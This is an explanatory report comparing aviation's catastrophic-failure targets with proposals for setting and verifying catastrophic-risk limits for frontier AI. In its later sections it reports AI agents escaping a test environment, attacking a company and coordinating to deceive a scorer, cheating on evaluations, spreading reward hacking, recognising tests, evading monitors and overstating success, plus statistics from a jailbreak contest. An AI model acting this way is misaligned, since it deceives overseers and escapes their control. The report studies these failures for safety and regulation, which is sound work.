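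The explanations overlap, which makes the safety record hard to interpret. The failure rates in a fault tree come partly from older airplanes, so the method already depends on designs changing slowly. Regulators also write lessons from accidents into the rules, as they did with the 2024 limits on latent failures. The ban on catastrophic single failures is part of the regulators' approach but does not depend on any probability. The battery case suggests that such protection matters a great deal, since an estimate can be wrong by a factor of several hundred without causing a crash. It is therefore hard to credit the calculations with most of the safety record, though they may still help engineers find weak designs.

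Better data could distinguish between the explanations. Manufacturers could publish their predictions for less severe failure conditions alongside what happened in service. In the fleet of 5,000 airliners, a condition with a true rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would occur about 30 times, enough to show whether the prediction was roughly right. Manufacturers would have to include the successful predictions, because investigators mostly publicise the failures. Accurate predictions for both new and old designs would favour the methods, while accuracy only for familiar equipment would favour Downer. Investigators could also record whether each unexpected failure came from a wrong failure rate or from a cause missing from the fault tree. Good results at 10⁻⁷ would still not prove that the same methods work at 10⁻⁹, where rarer shared causes may account for most failures.

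Air taxis will provide another comparison. EASA applies the 10⁻⁹ limit to those that carry paying passengers, but their manufacturers have no earlier generation in service to learn from. If the manufacturers use the same methods as airliner manufacturers and their aircraft have many more accidents caused by system failures, slow design change will look like the better explanation for airliners' low accident rate. The first results could come fairly early, because 300,000 flight hours without a catastrophic system failure would be enough to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a combined rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour. Ruling out a rate above the airliner allowance of 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million hours without such a failure.

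## Who could set a catastrophic-risk target for frontier AI, and in what units

An aviation authority decides how improbable a catastrophe has to be, and the manufacturer argues that its design meets that target. A frontier AI developer usually does both jobs itself. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and weigh it against the technology's benefits. Özcan finds that AI companies mostly govern themselves and that government oversight relies largely on their voluntary commitments.

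### What laws and codes say about acceptable risk

The European Union comes closest to asking for a target. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the Code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define tiers of risk by what the model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, these estimates can be scores such as "moderate", matrices of likelihood and severity, or probability distributions.

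The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. *Open Problems* reports that developers often omit this margin. It suggests that developers apply their criteria more consistently, as in aviation, where the FAA sets the limit for everyone. At present, two developers can follow the Code while accepting very different probabilities of the same disaster, and neither has to state the probability it accepts.

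California and New York have defined a catastrophe for frontier AI but not how improbable it must be, so their laws have no equivalent of aviation's "extremely improbable". California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, put the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

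International agreements have not set a number either. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to say at what point severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, but each could choose its own measure. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but it sets no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

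### Regulators, companies or panels

Koessler and colleagues favour having regulators set the limit because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, most of the victims will be neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders, so the company has less reason than a government to choose a strict limit. A company that chooses its limit after seeing the risk estimate can also persuade itself that the estimate is acceptable. Choosing the limit in advance makes that harder, but gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate. Regulators could check the estimates themselves, or require companies to divide a scenario into steps and ask different people about each. One assessor might estimate how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps the attacker release it.

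Koessler and colleagues propose that, for now, a risk limit should inform release decisions but not decide them by itself. A regulator or company would first state the limit, such as a maximum probability of a biological attack over a year. Analysts would then map how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the company added safeguards. That level would help the company set its capability threshold, which is easier to test for than the risk limit. If a later estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests. American nuclear regulators already use their safety goals in a similarly indirect way, to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

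Many experts would rather have a broader group decide. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and about 127 answered the question of who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
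|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the choice of thresholds (average 1.54). They were evenly divided over whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (average 0). Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are.

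The survey conflicts with Koessler and colleagues less than it seems to, because few regulators decide entirely alone. The FAA has the final say over its rules, but an advisory committee that included manufacturers drafted much of the text, and the public could comment. A panel could advise an AI regulator in the same way, combining what companies know about their models' abilities with government intelligence about who might misuse them. But AI companies could dominate a panel as manufacturers can dominate a technical committee, because they know the most about the technology and can afford to send people to every meeting.

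Dean Ball, lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, expects superintelligence fairly soon but considers most proposals for governing AI premature, according to Wiblin's summary of his views. Ball worries that heavy regulation could lock in bad arrangements, and prefers technical defences and private governance. A risk limit is less vulnerable to this objection than a list of compulsory safeguards, because companies remain free to find better ways of meeting it. A badly chosen limit could still be hard to change, as aviation's unchanged 10⁻⁹ figure suggests.

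In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reports a former safety lead's call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" in model releases. A regulator could require these practices without setting a target probability of catastrophe, because they concern how companies work.

### Limits that people have proposed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, based his target on nuclear power. If people accept a one in ten million chance of a meltdown per year, he told Whitworth (2025) in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In testimony on 2 December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, he put it "closer to 1 in 100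 million per year" and compared it with the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

Although Russell's limit is strict compared with most estimates of AI risk, it is lenient compared with the nuclear limit he started from, because it sets the acceptable probability of extinction only 10 to 100 times lower than that of a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people and the acceptable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing all eight billion people would be about one in eight trillion per year. Russell may have had good reasons not to set the limit that low, but the nuclear limit doesn't determine how much lower the limit for extinction should be.

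Russell also told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That multiple depends on the period over which the risk is spread. The heads of AI companies whom Whitworth cites put the probability of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, without a time limit. A 10 percent risk spread over a century is about 0.1 percent per year, which exceeds Russell's two limits by the factors he gave. If the same risk is spread over ten years, the factors are one million to ten million. An Anthropic safety researcher has estimated a risk of more than 10 percent over ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

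*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which the physicist Max Tegmark co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The name comes from a story, which the paper calls apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after estimating a chance of less than 3 × 10⁻⁵ that it would ignite the atmosphere. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark estimates the constant at 90 percent for highly advanced AI and wants companies to calculate their own figures. Someone would still have to decide what probability is acceptable.

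### Repeating the Concorde calculation for AI

The table compares the inputs to the British calculation with what a regulator would have for AI.

| Step | Concorde and the British code | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rate of catastrophe | About one severe accident per million flight hours | No comparable accident record |
| Share allotted to the technology | A tenth, roughly estimated from past accidents | No accidents from which to estimate a share |
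| Number of parts to divide it into | A hundred failure conditions, by assumption | An unknown number of pathways to harm, and several developers |
| Unit of exposure | One flight hour | A year, a model release or a single use |

Personal estimates are a poor substitute for an accident record. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a 99.99 percent probability of catastrophe from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war. The two men may not be estimating the same event, because some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

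The record so far puts only a loose limit on the rate of AI catastrophes. Even if no event since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 counts as one, four years without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about 0.75 per year, with 95 percent confidence. That calculation also assumes a constant rate, although the models have changed enormously.

Some dangers, such as criminal attacks on computer networks, existed long before AI, so a regulator could limit how much AI increases them. But developers measure the increase from different baselines, such as the world before AI, their own previous model, or a competitor's model. If each new model is allowed to raise the risk by 10 percent over the previous one, ten releases could multiply it by up to 2.6. *Open Problems* warns that total risk could grow in this way without anyone noticing. If the baseline is a competitor's model, each company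 could also excuse its own recklessness by pointing to everyone else's.

A regulator could avoid the missing accident rate by choosing a total directly and dividing it up. An illustrative budget might look like this:

1. Society accepts a probability of 10⁻⁴ per year, or one in 10,000, that AI causes a catastrophe.
2. Ten developers receive equal shares of 10⁻⁵.
3. Each developer divides its share among ten pathways, such as a biological attack or a loss of control, which leaves 10⁻⁶ for each.
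4. Each developer's systems handle 10¹² uses per year, or about three a day for each of a billion users.

10⁻⁴ ÷ 10 ÷ 10 ÷ 10¹² = 10⁻¹⁸ per use

The arithmetic is as simple as the British calculation, but the first number is a value judgment, and it means little until someone defines "catastrophe". A limit of one in 10,000 years would be very strict for an accident that kills 50 people, since airline accidents killed 394 people on board in 2025. For extinction, the same probability amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths per year in a population of eight billion. Russell's limit of one in 100 million amounts to 80 deaths per year.

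Consent matters here as well as the number of deaths. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing the passenger and two family members. Unlike the passenger, the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no opportunity to refuse. That is a reason to let the public influence the limit, though it does not determine what the limit should be.

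Dividing the total among developers is also a political choice, because equal shares would favour small companies and shares based on usage would favour the largest. If an eleventh developer arrived, either the others would have to give up part of their allowance or society would have to accept more risk. Aviation regulators avoid this problem because their limit applies to each flight hour, so a new manufacturer does not tighten the limit for the others.

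The number of pathways is partly a technical question, but it also depends on how analysts divide the risks. The EU Code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. An analyst could divide the first into dozens of weapons. A single limit on the combined risk would make the count less important. Koessler and colleagues explain that the FAA once applied a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ to each of three hazards from a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three together.

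But a combined limit requires someone to add the risks up. Explosions and toxic gas from a rocket can both be measured in casualties. AI may also cause economic losses, violations of rights and a general loss of trust, and *Open Problems* finds little research on whether the usual ways of combining risks work for such different harms. Developers also rarely say whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. In aviation, one catastrophic failure condition that breaks the rules blocks a design, however safe the rest of the airplane is.

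### A year, a release or a use

The flight hour suits aviation as a unit of risk because the people who benefit from flying are mostly the ones at risk. A passenger who flies twice as much gets twice the travel and takes about twice the risk.

A pandemic or an attack on a power grid could kill people who have never used the AI model that made it possible. If the number of uses grows tenfold under a fixed risk limit of 10⁻¹⁸ per use, the yearly risk to these people can also grow tenfold, even if they gain nothing from the extra uses. Lundberg's argument that regulators should limit the total number of accidents is therefore much stronger for AI than for airliners.

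Uses also vary far more in risk than flight hours do. A few requests from a group building a weapon may carry nearly all the risk of catastrophe, while a billion requests for recipes carry none. A developer could lower its average risk per use by attracting more requests for recipes, without making the dangerous requests any safer. A catastrophe could also happen without any customers, if a thief steals a model before its release or the model escapes control during testing. And a developer cannot count the uses of a model it has published for anyone to download.

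A limit per release would match the decision developers make. If ten developers each released ten models a year, a total of 10⁻⁴ would allow each release a probability of 10⁻⁶ across all pathways. But a model can cause harm for as long as people run it, and developers could stay within the limit by combining several changes into one release.

A similar problem arises in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, because its Compton constant covers a single instance of people or weaker AI systems trying to control a more powerful system. The probability of keeping control falls exponentially with the number of instances. If each instance has a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵, one per year gives a yearly risk of 0.003 percent, while one per day gives about 1.1 percent. A company that reported only the 0.003 percent figure could make a substantial risk look negligible.

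A limit per year for the whole world is probably the best starting point, because it protects non-users however much the industry grows. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months as a convenient period for companies, but point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A regulator would therefore have to count harm that this year's models cause later. It would also have to decide which deaths to attribute to AI. It might count a death that would not have happened without the model and that followed directly from the model's development or use, which would exclude deaths among workers who lost their jobs to AI. American nuclear regulators consider the population within 50 miles of a plant, but an AI regulator could not limit its count to one area.

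### Harm without an upper limit

The most severe class of failure in aviation starts at two deaths, and a crash rarely kills many more people than the airplane carries. Regulators can therefore use one limit for the whole class. California's definition of an AI catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and extends to the death of everyone.

Regulators in some other industries lower the permitted probability of an accident as the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues cite, caps the annual probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths at 10⁻⁵ ÷ N², so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. For 1,000 deaths, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per year. Extending the formula to eight billion deaths gives about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year, and no evidence about an AI system could plausibly show that its risk is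 that low.

Separate limits for different levels of harm would be more practical. Russell has asked governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence", according to NDTV, and participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues favoured different risk thresholds for different harms. But copying the levels from other industries would not settle what they should be, because those levels vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year, a factor of 100,000.

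### Whether rough inputs rule out a target

The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed these difficulties with AI companies, the EU AI Office, and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries at the 2025 AI Action Summit. According to OECD.AI's account, participants urged caution in comparing frontier AI with those industries because it is new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything, with few past incidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

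Aviation's history supports that reply, since there might be no 10⁻⁹ limit if British officials had waited for precise inputs. A target sets how much risk people are willing to accept, so a government can choose one before anyone knows how to measure the risk.

The guesses matter much more in the AI calculation, however. An AI regulator might reasonably start with a total anywhere from 10⁻⁴ to Russell's 10⁻⁸ per year, and divide it among 5 to 50 developers and 4 to 100 pathways. The limit for one pathway at one developer could then be anywhere from 2 × 10⁻¹² to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and the highest limit is 2.5 million times the lowest.

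British officials could also defend their result by pointing to the accident rate that the public already tolerated. Without such a rate, an AI regulator would have to look for a comparison elsewhere. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear plants with coal plants, which produced the same electricity, but nothing else offers quite the same benefits as AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore think a regulator may have to weigh costs and benefits directly, even though company revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery. For extinction, Russell's comparison with asteroids is easier to defend than most alternatives because it requires no estimate of AI's benefits or its accident rate. It rests only on the principle that a technology should not add much to a danger humanity already faces. The comparison does not cover an accident that kills a hundred people, so a regulator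 would have to judge that risk separately.

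## Whether any method can show that a frontier AI system meets a target

Suppose a government adopted the illustrative budget above and allowed each developer a probability of 10⁻⁶ per year for each pathway to catastrophe. For the cyberattack pathway, for example, a developer would have to show that its models will contribute to a catastrophic attack no more than about once in a million years. No existing method can support a figure that low. But aviation's methods have counterparts for AI, and some of those counterparts could already show that a risk is too high.

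### Finding hazards without a list of functions

A functional hazard assessment starts from a list of the airplane's functions. A general-purpose AI model has no such list, because its users decide what to do with it. Analysts therefore start from possible harms and the people who might cause them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combined types of attacker with types of target and methods of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the risk-management organisation SaferAI. The attackers ranged from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. The team kept nine scenarios after dropping combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI, and favouring attacks that were already common.

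Data exist on common attacks, but a list of such attacks leaves out unprecedented disasters. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A list of ways for criminals to misuse a released model would not have included this incident. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the finished model would also have missed it because it arose much earlier in development.

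*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a method called system-theoretic process analysis. Engineers map who or what controls each part of a system, then ask how each control action could be unsafe even if nothing has broken. In one of the paper's examples, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a biological laboratory protocol, and the human who could override it acts too late. The method suits failures like that of MCAS, where the software did what its designers intended. A developer that relied on the human to step in on time would be making the same kind of assumption that Boeing made about pilots.

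### Building a harm scenario in stages

Analysts can draw a fault tree for AI. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, with convincing fakes and failed human oversight among the branches. But the tree lacks failure rates. Engineers know how often a pump fails because they have watched many similar pumps under similar conditions. How often a model helps attackers changes with every new version, every new safeguard and every new trick that attackers share. It also depends on the software through which the model works, and OpenAI has found that changing this software can materially change a model's measured performance in cyber tests. Successive attacks are not independent trials either, because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, a phisher's first hundred failures help in designing the next attempt.

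Quantitative risk modelling fills the gap with expert judgment tied to test results. SaferAI describes its method in full in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applies it to cyberattacks in six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, such as ransomware against small companies.
2. Split it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Then split the chance of success into the stages of an attack.
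3. Estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, from incident data and expert review.
4. Choose tests that indicate how much an AI model could help with each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given test task.
6. Combine the answers, including the experts' uncertainty, by simulation.

The table shows the arithmetic with invented numbers. Each probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the previous stage, so multiplying them is valid even though the stages depend on one another.

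| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then encrypting the data | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$120 million** | **$432 million** |

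No factor rises by more than a third, yet the expected damage more than triples. Errors in the estimates multiply in the same way, so a single best guess for each factor would be misleading. Experts therefore give a best guess, the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A computer turns these answers into distributions, draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each repetition uses only one expert's answers. If it mixed answers from several experts, one person's high estimates would often cancel another's low ones, and the result would look more certain than the experts are.

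### What SaferAI's cyber models found

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Each expert made fifty estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and made them again after a discussion. For all nine scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. One human expert then looked for implausible values.

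With the AI of October 2025, expected annual damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the language model's reasoning that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so pulled the average down. So even the direction of an estimated effect may depend on how the estimator expresses uncertainty.

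For the one scenario that both the human experts and the language model assessed, the experts' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the model's. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. If three quantities are each 70 percent too low, their product is 97 percent too low.

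The human estimates also had problems. A few very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the distribution. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. Such answers can matter a good deal in a group of nine.

The choice of tests is another weakness. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures how well a model can deceive people, yet the largest increase at that level of AI was for phishing by amateurs, which depends on deception. SaferAI also assumed that attackers could use all of a model's dangerous abilities, so its results describe AI without effective safeguards. A developer that wanted credit for its safeguards would also have to estimate their effect.

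Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they express risk as expected damage in dollars per year. That unit can't show whether a developer has met a limit on catastrophes, because an expected loss of $1 billion per year could mean a thousand attacks that each cost $1 million or a one in a thousand chance of an attack that costs $1 trillion.

### Copies that fail together

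An airliner's manufacturer has to check whether two computers could contain the same mistake. An AI developer usually knows already that two copies of a model do, because every copy has the same weights. A trick that gets past the training of one copy will probably work on millions of them on the same day.

The problem extends to safeguards that use AI to check AI. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in one task in 1,000, and a monitoring model misses one dangerous action in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. But if the monitor is a copy of the agent and shares a blind spot with it, the monitor might miss one in ten of that agent's dangerous actions, and the rate would be one in 10,000 tasks. To support the figure of one in 100,000, the developer would have to test the monitor on the agent's own dangerous actions, and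 the developer may have seen very few of them.

Agents also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Two given neighbours would both cheat in about one trial in 2,500 if each cheated independently at the lower rate, but in about one in 114 if the second followed the first 44 percent of the time.

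Cheats still influenced other agents after they were caught. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw it cheated anyway. Aviation's calculations assume that a failed part poses no further danger once mechanics find and replace it. When AI agents read one another's work, developers may have to remove every record of a failure as well as fix it.

### Assuring the training, and tests that a model may recognise

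Aviation relies on development assurance where it has no failure rate. Some evidence suggests that careful training matters in the same way for frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and the institute concludes that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour.

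Nobody has a list of AI training practices comparable to the 71 objectives for level A aviation software, or a long service record to support such a list. The learning assurance proposed for aircraft depends on defining the conditions in which a component will operate, which a developer cannot do for a model that people use for almost anything.

Training can also remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, includes guidance on whether a developer's training may suppress signs of worse misalignment. Suppose a company penalises an agent whenever a monitor catches it deceiving users. The agent may learn to be honest or to deceive only where the monitor does not look, and the monitored results would improve by the same amount either way.

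The hardest difference between AI and aircraft parts is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better, whereas a pump works the same way on a test bench as in flight under the same physical conditions. Engineers could add a margin for this, as EASA does for learned components, but they would have no basis for choosing its size if the model behaved well because it had detected the test.

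Asking models about cheating does not solve the problem. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning. AISI's automated monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds. Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating.

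### What measured failure rates can support

Outside testers now publish misbehaviour rates for many models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

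This kind of cheating is not itself a catastrophe, and nobody knows what fraction of it could lead to one. The size of the test also limits what it could show. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, but Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, which would make 125 runs if each scenario had one variant. Testers learn less from repeating a scenario than from running a new one.

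The next table applies the earlier testing arithmetic to samples of different sizes. One sample comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research group Transluce.

| Independent trials | Highest failure rate still plausible after no failures (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 25 (one per Gray Swan scenario) | 11 percent |
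| 125 (five runs of each) | 2.4 percent |
| 8,600 (Zhang's sessions) | 0.035 percent |
| 3 million | 0.0001 percent, or 10⁻⁶ |

Zhang found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 percent of sessions and of agents overstating their success in about another 2 percent. Samples of this size are large enough to compare models and find common faults, but far too small to show that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁶. A limit per use would have to be lower still.

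Deliberate misuse makes averages even less informative. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to get past the safeguards of 26 models. They succeeded 157,308 times (2.8 percent). If every message had the same independent chance of success, anyone who sent a hundred would have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200, but only about a quarter of participants (1,179 people) ever succeeded. Many may have given up early, but the figures still suggest that success depended heavily on who was attacking and which model they chose. A developer worried about a biological attack has to plan for the most skilled attacker. The FAA leaves sabotage out of its probability calculations for much the same reason.

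### A proposal that follows aviation's division of work

Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement that resembles type certification. A regulator would require developers to model their risks through detailed scenarios, including how the steps depend on one another. Independent experts would audit the models. The regulator would then compare the results with limits that society had already chosen, and decide on that basis whether to certify a system for deployment. The proposal leaves the limits to policymakers.

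Touzet and colleagues also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures is one such guarantee. Frontier AI has no equivalent, because developers do not understand how a large network works well enough to prove that it will never do a particular thing. The team therefore wants more research into AI that people can verify mathematically. That would help only with harms that can be defined precisely. For example, it is easier to prove that a program never sends data to an outside address than that it never helps anyone build a weapon.

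Murray and colleagues' approach would replace the capability thresholds that most developers use now. Citing Campos and colleagues (2025), they object to relying on those thresholds because a company that does not measure risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce that risk, or whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Many researchers prefer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It resembles the file that an aircraft manufacturer gives the aviation authority. A safety case can use evidence without probabilities. For instance, a developer might argue that its model is too weak to help with a certain kind of attack, though such arguments will fail as models improve. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases aren't meant to map every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They don't reject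 safety cases, but would include risk models in the evidence.

### Who could write the methods

An auditor needs an agreed method, and Touzet and colleagues leave open which international bodies should set the norms. SAE's S-18 committee sets such norms in aviation. Three organisations could do something similar for AI, but none has yet published a procedure for estimating the probability that a frontier model causes a catastrophe.

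The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have the broadest membership. Their Guide 51 (2014) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which fits the kind of target aviation uses. ISO 31000 (2018) defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. Touzet and colleagues consider this definition less suitable because the standard deals more with an organisation's own risks than with safety. ISO and IEC also published two standards specifically for AI in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company should manage its AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks.

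A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. In October 2025 it opened a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, to public comment. Once the EU recognises such a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers, so the standard has more legal weight than an ARP. But the European Commission requested these standards for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and developers of frontier models have the separate Code of Practice.

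The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has the most direct experience. It has published technical reports on testing for dangerous abilities and on safeguards. It is an industry body, whereas the FAA helped to start and lead S-18. A government could ask for a committee like S-18 for AI, but there is not yet much accepted practice in estimating AI risk for it to write down. The committee could probably agree on how to document a scenario, choose experts and report uncertainty sooner than on how to calculate a final probability.

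### Who would check the work

Developers have recently begun to let outsiders check their safety claims from inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and no equity in the company they evaluate. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

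OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project whose questions included whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the programme looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

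The terms have nevertheless improved since the summer. The table includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report: Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Review | What the evaluators could use | Who controlled publication |
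|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR on automated research, November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
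| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outside evaluator can thus disagree with a developer in public, but readers cannot judge the disagreement very well. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

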